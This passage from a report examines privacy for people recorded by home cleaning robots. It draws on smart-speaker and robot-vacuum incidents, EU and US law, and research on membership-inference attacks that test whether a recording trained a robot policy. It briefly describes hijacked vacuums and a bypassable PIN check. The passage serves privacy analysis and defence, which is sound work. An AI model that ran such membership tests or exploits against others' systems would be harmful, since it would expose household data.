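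At Tau, the customer can request deletion after a cleaning visit, so a friend who was recorded would have to persuade the customer to ask. The request might remove an hour of useful work to protect someone who was in the room for ten minutes. One visit is about half a percent of the cleanings Tau had completed by November, but the loss would hardly matter to the company if it grew as planned. Deletion also comes too late to stop the operator or a labeller from seeing a child in the video, and the robot's maker may already have trained on it.

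For this dinner, the strongest protection would be a rule that the robot saves nothing for training while anyone who has not agreed is in view. This would cover both the child and the friend. Of these measures, it would also most hinder a maker that wants to teach its robots to work around people, unless the maker could get similar scenes from people who had agreed to take part.

### Data as the price of a working robot

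Makers defend the recording as necessary to build a working product. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told the Wall Street Journal. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* reports that the main goal of placing an earlier version of NEO in homes was to collect training data. Tau says real work in real homes is "the only way we know" to build a robot that cleans by itself.

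A cheap cleaning in return for footage seems a fair bargain for an informed adult customer, though people feel very differently about it. Koch, Tau's chief executive, told MarketWatch that many people would never want a camera in the house, while many others "just want us to fold their underwear". MarketWatch's reporter, who was somewhere in between, put away mail and taped paper over personal photos before Tau's robots arrived, and wondered afterwards whether this had been paranoid. Unlike most dinner guests, though, the reporter knew what was coming and had time to prepare.

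Bystanders have not agreed to exchange recordings of themselves for a discount on the robot. A partner or child at least gets a cleaner kitchen, but a visiting friend gets no discount, even though recordings like these have a market price. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data from specialist firms, according to Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, cited by PYMNTS. Guests also appear in their hosts' photographs and on their doorbell cameras, as a robot maker might point out, and those recordings can be intrusive too. But a holiday photograph does not usually give a robot company a perpetual licence to train on it.

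A maker that needs home data does not necessarily need it from everyone. If 1X lets any owner opt out, it must expect to manage without data from some homes, and it could in principle offer the same choice to other residents and visitors. A maker could also rely more on recordings of human behaviour, as Figure does. These raise the same question of consent, but a company that pays people to record chores can ask everyone in the room beforehand.

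Silence from a bystander is weak evidence of agreement. One of Bell and colleagues' participants called the amount that technology companies know about people "so terrifying", then accepted it as "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies". Børnich used "social contract" for a deal that customers willingly make, but the participant seemed to mean something closer to giving up.

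The default setting also matters a great deal. Matic, which makes robot vacuums, asks new owners to opt in before it logs data about how they use the machine. An opt-out like 1X's leaves training on until the owner turns it off, which a guest cannot do for them. A maker could instead leave training off until every adult in the household agreed, with a parent deciding for the children, and pause it when visitors came. Neither Tau nor 1X has published figures on how many households would agree, so it is hard to tell how much data they would lose.

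## What smart speakers and robot vacuums did with recordings from homes

Smart speakers and robot vacuums have been in homes longer than Tau and 1X, which are too new there to show what a company does with household recordings after several years. The makers of the speakers and vacuums also used recordings from private homes to train shared models. Journalists, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers have since uncovered a good deal about who heard or saw those recordings and how long the companies kept them.

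### How a speaker records by accident

A smart speaker listens all the time for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and normally sends audio to the maker's servers only after it detects one. The detector runs on the speaker itself, so it has to be small. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took apart the software of an Amazon Echo and found that the detector for the wake word "Computer" took up less than two megabytes.

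The detector scores sound between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57, the Echo lights up and starts uploading. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to detect then. A larger program on Amazon's servers checks the same audio and stops the upload if it finds no wake word. By that time Amazon has received at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the upload can last ten seconds or more.

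A lower activation threshold makes a smart speaker more responsive but also causes more accidental recordings. The maker's choice of threshold affects everyone in the room, since a visitor's voice can activate the speaker as easily as the owner's.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often smart speakers activate by accident. The researchers played 134 hours of television, about a million words from 12 shows, to speakers running the Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft assistants. They did this twice in a Boston laboratory and twice in London, where they did not test Microsoft's speaker. Cameras recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers discarded any activation where the subtitles contained the wake word.

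The best-known figure from Dubois and colleagues, 0.95 accidental activations per hour, comes from one device, the Google Home Mini, during one show, *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the worst devices had a rate of 0.40 per hour. That is an upper limit for a single playing, because it counts the distinct activations from two playings of the shows but divides by the length of one. The true rate for those devices was between 0.20 and 0.40. At that rate, a home with four hours of similar speech a day would have roughly 300 to 600 accidental activations a year.

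Most accidental activations were short, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds. The researchers found no evidence that speakers recorded constantly. The same dialogue often activated a speaker once and then failed to do so again, which would make it hard for a family to learn which phrases to avoid. The television show *Narcos* caused the most activations per word, mostly through dialogue in Spanish or poorly pronounced English. People who speak a language other than English at home may therefore be recorded more often, though television played inside an insulated cabinet only roughly approximates conversation in a home.

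### The people who listened

Speaker makers employed people to compare recordings with the software's transcripts and correct the mistakes. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that it had reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant clips. In 153 of them, nobody had said the wake word, according to PPC Land (2026). The reporters traced one couple and played them a recording, in which the couple recognised their son and grandchild. Google said its reviewers listened to only 0.2% of clips.

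Later that month the *Guardian* published the account of an Apple subcontractor whose job was to judge whether Siri had been triggered correctly. The subcontractor said accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* Other press reports that year described people listening to Alexa recordings. Schönherr and colleagues note that many companies paused human review after the public reaction.

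The subcontractor's job helps to explain why private conversations reached reviewers. To fix a faulty wake-word detector, a company needs examples of the detector's mistakes, which are recordings of people who were not talking to the smart speaker. The account holder had accepted the company's terms but had not chosen to start those recordings, and children and visitors had usually not even accepted the terms.

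### Alexa and children's voices

On May 31, 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, accusing it of breaking a federal law on children's online privacy. The law requires a service for children under 13 to get parental consent before collecting their data, and forbids it to keep the data longer than reasonably necessary.

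According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even when parents asked, it failed to remove transcripts from all its databases. The FTC's complaint also alleged that Amazon used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. Children's accents and speech patterns differ from adults', so their recordings were especially useful for training. Amazon replied that it required verifiable parental consent before enabling its children's service, and that parents could easily delete recordings and transcripts.

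A federal court entered the agreed order on July 19, 2023. Amazon had to pay a $25 million penalty and delete any child's profile unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. When users or parents asked, Amazon also had to delete voice recordings, location data and children's personal information, and it could no longer use that data to create or improve any product. The government's summaries of the order include no requirement to delete or retrain models already trained on the recordings.

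The FTC sought a broader remedy in a case it announced the same day against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. It alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor view customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million in refunds (Claims Journal, 2023) and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. For a company whose main asset is one shared robot policy, a similar deletion order could cost far more than a $25 million penalty.

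### Later settings and settlements

Until March 28, 2025, owners of a few Echo models in the United States could select "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept the audio of their requests on the device. Amazon then withdrew the setting and told those customers that new generative AI features needed its cloud. They could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they could no longer use Alexa without sending them. The change applied to speakers people already owned, including any they had bought for that setting.

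Apple and Google both settled class actions that began in 2019. Apple agreed to pay $95 million. The judge signed the approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) on September 22, 2025, although *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Lowey, gives the date of final approval as October 16. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to explain more fully what customers agree to when they opt in to helping improve Siri, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Claimants received about $8 per device, up to $40.10 in total, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

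Google denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $68 million. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on October 13, 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims. About $22.7 million of the fund will go to lawyers' fees. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists only monetary benefits, with no deletion of recordings or models.

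Bystanders did worse than buyers in both settlements. Apple's settlement covered only people who had owned or bought a Siri device. Google's also covered members of a user's household, so a partner or child could claim for an accidental recording, but a dinner guest who neither used Google Assistant nor lived with a user could not. Under Google's settlement, buyers were due to receive roughly $18 to $56 each, while people claiming only because Google had recorded them or shared their recordings were due about $2 to $10. Buyers were due more partly because their legal case was stronger. Before the settlement, the court had allowed only buyers to sue as a group, for breach of contract and unfair competition.

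Both cases also took a long time. Apple's payments began in January 2026, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*, about six and a half years after the *Guardian* report. A robot maker that released a new policy only once a month would have released nearly 80 in that time.

### Roomba images from test homes

iRobot, the American company that makes Roomba vacuums, wanted pictures of real homes to teach its robots to recognise obstacles. It collected them with development versions of the Roomba J7 in the homes of employees and paid volunteers. The robots sent images to iRobot's servers, and iRobot shared them with data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, as the reporter Eileen Guo explained to Marketplace. Gig workers then marked the objects in each picture.

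In 2020, some of these workers, in Venezuela, posted at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their jobs. The people pictured included a minor and a woman sitting on a toilet. The leak became public only in December 2022, when MIT Technology Review published Guo's investigation.

The testers had signed agreements, and several shared copies with MIT Technology Review. The agreements allowed iRobot to use images and video for machine learning but never explicitly said that other people would look at them, according to the magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). iRobot responded that tests involving labelling had additional terms. One tester, who worked in IT at a bank, thought the company had disclosed the collection responsibly and pointed out that the robot carried a sticker about video recording. He or she still objected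 to a system that let a contractor export the pictures, a problem that better consent forms would not have fixed.

The forms also relied on one person to agree for everyone in the home. iRobot said that testers were encouraged to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from the spaces where the robot operated. Testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the vacuum several times a week for weeks. A parent who followed the advice about children would have had to keep them out of those spaces during every run.

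iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI soon after the magazine asked about the images. It said that it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 leaked pictures, but other testers who contacted the magazine had heard nothing from the company.

### Ecovacs and the hacked vacuums

iRobot's defence was that the images came from paid testers, and that it had shared no customer data. Ecovacs did train on its customers' data. It confirmed in 2024 that it used recordings from owners who had opted in to its "Product Improvement Program". Its engineers had explained the need in 2020: they could find no public dataset that showed homes from the height of a vacuum cleaner.

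An owner who joined might not have realised how much the company could collect. According to Schneier, the privacy policy, in another part of the app, covered maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and video. The policy also let Ecovacs keep and use recordings that the owner had deleted through the app. The opt-in did not record whether anyone else in the home consented.

Attackers then took over some Ecovacs vacuums and used them to shout racial slurs, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. They got in by "credential stuffing", trying passwords stolen from other services. A PIN was meant to protect the camera, but the app checked it on the attacker's own phone, so an attacker could bypass the check. According to the same comment, two security researchers had demonstrated this flaw at a conference about ten months earlier. Declining the improvement programme would not have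 protected an owner, because the attackers used the ordinary remote connection.

### What carries over to a humanoid

A smart speaker's wake word roughly separates requests from private conversation, and accidental recordings cross that boundary. Tau's robot has no equivalent, because its cameras run for the whole visit and record the child in the hallway during normal work. It also records far more than a speaker does by accident. Even 600 accidental activations a year, at ten seconds each, would produce 100 minutes of audio. A weekly one-hour visit from Tau would exceed that in the second week, with video from three cameras. However, the customer booked the robot and knows when it is there.

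Outside labelling is also a concern for Tau, which uses a labelling company too. Labellers may find it harder to avoid seeing anything private in its robots' recordings than in a vacuum's pictures. A labeller can mark a chair leg in a single picture taken near the floor, but judging whether a robot folded a towel properly may require several minutes of video from head height, including whoever walked through the room. Remote operators also see inside the home, though Tau has more control over staff in its own facility than iRobot had over gig workers on another continent.

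iRobot could also separate its testers from its customers. For Tau they are the same people, and 1X has said that it trains on tasks in its owners' homes. A leak from either fleet could therefore expose people who thought of themselves as buying a cleaning service or an appliance.

Robot makers have much the same reasons as speaker companies for keeping recordings too long. Amazon could always say that another year of children's speech might improve Alexa, and Tau, which also keeps recordings indefinitely by default, can say that an old episode might help train the next policy. Like the speaker companies, robot makers also have a particular reason to keep recordings of failures, which in a home may include the moments when a child got in the way or someone shouted at the robot.

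A change of terms could be harder to escape with a home robot. Anyone who disliked Amazon's decision in 2025 could unplug a fairly cheap speaker, but someone who had paid $20,000 for a NEO would lose much more money by giving it up if 1X stopped letting owners opt out of contributing training data. Tau's customers could stop booking, but that would not take back the footage or revoke the licence they had already given.

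Processing data on the device is a safeguard that vacuums can use more easily than today's humanoids. Ecovacs's engineers planned to run their trained model on the vacuum without an internet connection, so that everyday cleaning would not require sending pictures away. A robot that depends on a remote operator has to transmit video even for a chore like making the bed. Its maker could delete the video afterwards, but the video would still have to leave the home until the robot could work alone.

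Remote operation also makes a break-in more serious. Someone who hijacks a robot vacuum can watch and talk through it and drive it around the floor. With a humanoid, a hijacker could also use the robot's hands, because its maker has already built a system for operating them remotely.

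## Legal duties when a home is recorded for training

The Alexa order rested on a law that protects only children under 13. An adult guest filmed by a robot has to rely on other rules, which depend heavily on where the home is. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. The United States has no federal equivalent, so a robot maker's duties there come from laws that apply only under particular conditions.

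Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. With a home robot, that could be the customer, the maker or both.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so a host can photograph guests for a family album without giving them a privacy notice.

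The leading case on the limits of this exemption involved František Ryneš, a Czech man whose windows had been broken several times. He installed a camera under the eaves that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After another attack, the recordings identified two suspects, and one of them questioned whether the camera was legal. *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says that the Czech data-protection office fined Ryneš. The court held that the exemption did not cover the camera.

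The judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, exempts a recording only if it takes place in the "purely" personal or household setting of the person who makes it. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outside that setting. This applied even though only Ryneš could access the recordings and the disk overwrote itself when full. Address books stay exempt, although they contain information about other people. A court could still weigh Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property, so the ruling did not make the camera illegal. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, but the exemption has the same wording today.

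A robot that records only inside its owner's kitchen is closer to a private address book than to a security camera mounted outside the house. An owner who replays the video to find out which guest broke a glass would probably be covered by the household exemption in data protection law. The exemption would be harder to claim if the robot also filmed the pavement through the window, or if the owner posted the video online.

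### Why the maker is responsible

The GDPR's household exemption covers only individuals engaged in personal or household activities, so it does not cover a company training a commercial policy. The GDPR's preamble adds that the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household recording. The law can therefore apply to the robot maker's copy of a video even if the host's copy of the same video is exempt.

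By the reasoning the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applies to voice assistants, a robot maker is the controller of any episode it adds to its training data. The maker could not claim to be only a "processor", which handles the video on the customer's behalf and has fewer duties. *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), published by the EDPB, which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, rejects a similar argument, using the example of a bank whose customers manage their accounts by voice. The bank is the controller for that service, but if the assistant's designer also uses the recordings to improve its own speech recognition, the designer becomes the controller for that use.

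### Registered, non-registered and accidental users

The guidelines sort the people around a voice assistant into three groups, which fit a home robot fairly well:

| Group | With a voice assistant | With a home robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered user | Bought the device or set up the account | The account holder |
| Non-registered user | Knowingly uses someone else's assistant | A guest who asks the robot to take a plate |
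| Accidental user | Activates the assistant without knowing it | Someone whose remark the robot mistakes for an instruction |

The maker has to inform everyone whose data it uses, at the latest when it starts to use the data, though the EDPB concedes that this could be especially difficult in practice. The maker also has to know whose consent it has. The EDPB concludes that companies should use the data of non-registered users only to carry out their requests. Under that rule, a robot could use its cameras to take an unregistered guest's plate, but the maker could not keep the recording for training. If a reviewer discovers a recording that began with a mistaken activation, the company should delete it immediately and not use it for any purpose, although speaker companies wanted such recordings to fix their wake-word detectors.

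A child who runs past the robot makes no request, so fits none of the groups. The EDPB recommends filtering out background voices so that the device records only the user. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be to blur bystanders or discard the images.

The restriction on training comes partly from the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a user's connected device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. An internet-connected robot would probably count as such a device. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and no European regulator seems to have applied them to a humanoid.

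They also reject keeping recordings indefinitely unless a user asks for deletion, which is Tau's default in San Francisco. If someone withdraws consent, the company has to stop training on their data but does not have to delete a model it has already trained.

### Consent and legitimate interests

A controller needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. The customer's contract can cover using cameras to wash the dishes, but the EDPB says it generally cannot cover improving the service. Its main reason, which concerns voice assistants, is that they already work when customers buy them. Although a robot maker could argue that its product does not yet work without more data, a remote operator can wash the dishes without anyone keeping the video. Guests also have no contract with the maker.

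That leaves consent and "legitimate interests". Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given, and people can withdraw it. A maker has to ask separately about each purpose, so agreeing to remote operation does not mean agreeing to training. The host cannot consent for an adult guest. Under the guidelines, a child under 16 needs a parent's permission, though EU countries can lower that age to 13.

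A maker relying on legitimate interests could train on the video without asking first, but it would have to justify doing so, and people could object afterwards. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for AI models. The first step requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real, which should be easy to show for teaching a robot to load a dishwasher.

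The maker then has to show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Human video of the kind Figure used makes this harder to show, because a company can record it with everyone's agreement. But human video doesn't contain robot mistakes, so the maker has a good argument for keeping episodes in which the robot drops a plate, though a weaker one for keeping a guest's face in them.

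Finally, the rights and interests of the people recorded must not outweigh the maker's interest. Authorities can consider what those people would reasonably expect, given where the maker collected the data and whether they have any relationship with it. A dinner guest has no relationship with the maker and is in a private home. Blurring or quickly deleting recordings could help the maker's case, but only if this goes beyond what the law already requires.

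The EDPB does not rank the legal grounds, so legitimate interests remain a possible ground. But this ground looks weak for recognisable guests, particularly since the earlier guidelines warn that relying on it could undermine the ePrivacy Directive's protection. Video of a home may also reveal someone's health or religion, and the GDPR usually requires explicit consent for such data.

If a maker trains a model on video unlawfully, the authorities decide case by case what to do, and in serious cases they could order the maker to delete the model. Their decision depends partly on whether the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. The EDPB says that unlawful training should not affect the later use of an anonymous model, so a maker could be fined for collecting the video and still keep the policy.

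### What triggers the American rules

Federal law requires only one participant's consent to record a conversation, but about a dozen states require everyone's. California's eavesdropping law applies when someone intentionally records a confidential conversation without that consent. It does not cover silent video, so Tau avoids it by disabling the microphones. A robot with working microphones could avoid it by clearly announcing that it was recording, because people who kept talking could no longer reasonably expect the conversation to be confidential. If the maker recorded them secretly, each person could sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

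Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release from a person before collecting their fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or scan of hand or face geometry, even if they are not a customer. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. An ordinary photograph does not trigger the law, and ordinary video probably does not either, but using software to recognise faces in the video can.

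An automatic guest mode that scanned faces would therefore need a written release from the visitor it is meant to avoid recording. The EDPB describes the same problem with voice recognition, which has to compare everyone's voice to pick out the registered user. Measuring a guest's fingers, as a robot does when it takes a plate from them, is less likely to trigger the Illinois law, because a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that the law does not cover measurements that cannot identify anyone.

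The federal children's privacy rule applies to online services directed at children under 13, and to services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Biometric identifiers now count as personal information. Companies need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosing data to train AI is not integral.

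A cleaning robot is not directed at children, but a remote operator who sees a six-year-old on the live feed knows a child is there. It is less clear that the maker is collecting information "from" a child who merely runs past. The rule is more likely to apply if a child tells the robot to pick up a toy, because the children in the Alexa case were also talking to the device.

### When the AI Act would apply to a home robot

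Privacy law protects the people in the recordings. The EU's AI Act also regulates what repeated training does to the system. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

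A home robot does not count as high-risk just because it has cameras or uses AI. There are two ways it could qualify:

| Route | Condition | Date of application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive use | The system does something on the Act's list, such as recognising emotions or monitoring workers | December 2, 2027 |
| Product safety | The AI is a regulated product or its safety component, and the product needs an outside safety assessment | August 2, 2028 |

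Both dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the original deadlines. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide to the change, adds that systems already on the market generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. It is an open question whether a retraining round would count as such a change for a maker that releases a new policy every month.

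Most home robots are more likely to face high-risk AI requirements through product safety law. The 2026 amendment also took machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. SRD Rechtsanwälte says that these requirements have to apply from August 2, 2028. Article 15 of the AI Act would therefore apply only indirectly to a robot that counts as machinery, and the robot's protection against feedback loops and data poisoning will depend on what the Commission writes.

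### Self-evolving behaviour in machinery law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. It requires an outside assessment of machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. The maker must assess hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

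The requirement for a "defined task" fits poorly with a policy marketed for its ability to learn new tasks. The regulation also requires certain safety systems to log data about their decisions. Makers must keep these logs for a year and may use them only to show the authorities that the machine complies, so this duty does not justify keeping household video for training.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that changed its own policy overnight would be a clear case. A fleet policy that stays fixed until the maker sends out a new version is harder to classify, although its behaviour may change just as much over a year.

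A maker could also try to keep the policy out of the safety system, for example by adding a fixed limit on the arm's force and an independent stop button, and then argue that the policy only does the chores. That argument might not succeed under the AI Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that an AI system can be high-risk because of realistic failures as well as its stated purpose, and a force limit would not stop a robot from leaving a pan on a hot stove.

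Some home robots may not count as machinery, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that a family buys for housework might be excluded, while one that a cleaning company brings to the home probably would not. Radio-equipment law lets makers assess ordinary safety themselves, so the family's humanoid might not need the outside assessment that would make it high-risk. The text therefore seems to allow lighter rules for a robot kept in a home with a toddler than for one that visits for an hour, which would be odd.

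### San Mateo County's permits

On August 11, 2026, supervisors in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, unanimously passed a resolution directing staff to draft an ordinance regulating commercial robots, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) reports that the plans included permits and emergency kill switches.

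The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports that the supervisors voted 4–0 on September 15 to advance the ordinance, which covers businesses in unincorporated areas. These businesses would need permits for robots that have lithium-ion batteries and cameras or other sensors, and that operate with some autonomy in spaces accessible to workers or the public. They would also have to disclose safety information and make plans for any workers the robots displaced. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported on September 18 that final adoption was pending and that the ordinance would take effect 30 days after adoption. No report of a final vote seems to have appeared by early December.

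The ordinance is mainly about battery fires and lost jobs. Its sponsor, Ray Mueller, told KQED that permit data would help the county track the robots' spread. None of the reported provisions would require a guest's consent to training, and a private kitchen may not count as a space accessible to workers or the public.

### One guest in Berlin and in San Francisco

Suppose a friend comes to dinner and hands a plate to a robot from a commercial cleaning service. The robot records silent video without recognising faces, and its maker keeps the episode for training. The host has accepted the terms, but nobody has asked the friend for consent.

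If a home robot in Berlin recorded a visiting friend handing it a plate, the host would probably be exempt from the GDPR, but the robot's maker would not, even if its offices were in California. The maker would have to tell the friend about the recording and would need a legal ground for training on it, the safest being the friend's consent. Handing over a plate is not consent to training, and under the voice-assistant guidelines the maker should use the friend's data only to have the robot take the plate. Even without an account, the friend could ask for a copy of the video, object to its use or request its deletion. If the maker refused, the friend could complain to Berlin's data-protection commissioner. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

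The same recording would probably be legal in San Francisco. The eavesdropping law would not apply because there is no sound, and the Illinois law would not apply because the robot is in California and does not scan faces. The friend is too old for the children's rule. A lawsuit for invasion of privacy would be difficult if the robot was in plain view and the friend walked up to it.

California has a general consumer privacy law that lets residents request deletion of their data, whether or not they are customers. It covers only businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in personal data on a large scale. Tau's couple of hundred cleanings, at no more than $100 each, would have earned it at most about $20,000. If 1X delivered all 10,000 of its preordered robots at $20,000 each, it would take in $200 million and be covered. A guest of a NEO owner might then have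 a right to deletion that a guest of a Tau customer lacks, but 1X still would not need the guest's permission before recording.

A few changes to the dinner would alter the result. If the robot recorded the conversation secretly, that could be a crime in both cities, since Germany also prohibits unauthorised recordings of private speech. If the guest were six years old and gave the robot instructions, the maker would probably need a parent's permission in San Francisco too. If the robot scanned faces to tell guests from residents, the maker would generally need the friend's explicit consent in Berlin, but California has no equivalent of Illinois's requirement for a written release.

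## What a trained policy keeps of a home

If the friend in Berlin asked the maker to delete the data from the dinner, the maker might have to remove the stored footage, the copies and labels made from it, and its influence on the policy's weights (parameters).

The footage is the easiest to find, but copies and labels spread further. A labelling company may hold clips, engineers may have put the recording of the dinner in a test set, and the outcome label can remain after the video is deleted. A maker with good records could still delete all of these.

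Removing the dinner from the weights is harder, because no part of them stores it. Each training step slightly changed many of the weights in response to a mixture of episodes, and later steps built on those changes. That is why Tau says deletion cannot "un-train" a model, and why the order against Ring required the company to delete whole models.

### Testing whether an episode was in the training data

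Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a target model's responses to its training records differ from its responses to other records. The test worked on models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

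Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, carried out the first systematic study of such tests on VLAs. They fine-tuned each of three models (OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0.5) on half of the demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and kept the other half for comparison.

Their most useful test gives the model a recorded image and instruction, then compares the action it generates, *â*, with the recorded action, *a*. The score is

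*s* = −‖*â* − *a*‖₁,

which is minus the sum of the absolute differences. A score close to zero suggests that the model has trained on that moment. To test a whole episode, the attacker averages the scores. Two other tests ignore the recorded actions and measure only how smooth the generated movements are, on the theory that a model moves more steadily through situations it has trained on.

The table shows the AUC, averaged over four groups of tasks. The AUC is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

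| Test | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action error, one moment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Action error, whole episode | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Change between successive actions, whole episode | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Curvature of the movement, whole episode | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

An attacker can therefore learn about the training data from generated actions alone, without seeing the model's internal probabilities. The tests that used only the smoothness of movement were nearly perfect on OpenVLA but much weaker on the other two models. All the tests in the table also require the recorded images and the original instruction, so a visitor who only watches a robot work could not run them.

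The leak came from the fine-tuning. On one group of tasks, the action-error test did no better than chance on OpenVLA before fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.50. The AUC rose to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot's success rate was 60% after 1,000 steps and about 70% later on, so stopping early would have reduced the leak but made the robot fail more often.

These results probably overstate how much a policy trained on a large home fleet's data would leak. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on only about 200 demonstrations at a time. For one group of tasks, they drew 3.2 million training samples from 216 demonstrations, or about 15,000 from each. Each demonstration therefore supplied nearly 0.5% of the samples, compared with about 0.03% for an episode in the 16-robot run described earlier. Peng and colleagues point out that models trained on large datasets for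 only a few passes tend to show weaker signs of which examples they were trained on. They did not test training on that scale because it was too expensive. Their setup is closer to a new service fine-tuning its policy on a couple of hundred cleanings.

### What a leak would reveal about a household

A positive membership test would indicate that the maker had trained on a recording, perhaps after the household had opted out. It would not reveal what the recording shows, because the person running the test already has it or something close to it. Sometimes membership is itself sensitive. One of the datasets that Shokri and colleagues used came from hospital discharges, so being in it meant having been a patient. If a maker fine-tuned a policy on recordings of home health care, membership could similarly suggest that someone in the home was receiving care.

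A policy adapted to one household can reveal more. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, describes how anyone with access to a personalised policy can run it and infer the user's preferences from what the robot does. Its actions might show where a family keeps its medicines, for example. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) proposes a digital key that unlocks the personalised behaviour. Anyone without the key gets the general policy. The key protects preferences in a personalised policy, but does not remove a household's data from a shared one.

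Nobody seems to have reconstructed a room from the weights of a VLA. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) comes nearest, recovering floor plans from navigation policies in a simple grid world. Its program guessed floor plans, worked out the best policy for each and compared that policy's actions with the target's. It then combined and altered the guesses that matched best and repeated the process. On average it recovered 95.83% of a floor plan from one type of policy. But each policy had learned a single map with a fixed goal, and could follow the same route even after the researchers removed the obstacles. A fleet policy has to work in many homes, so storing any one layout would help it less.

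Training updates can reveal much more than finished weights. In federated learning, each robot keeps its recordings and sends the maker only the model updates computed from them. *FedVLA* (2025) applies this approach to VLAs. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) used 120 simulated room layouts to show that such updates could expose a robot's camera images.

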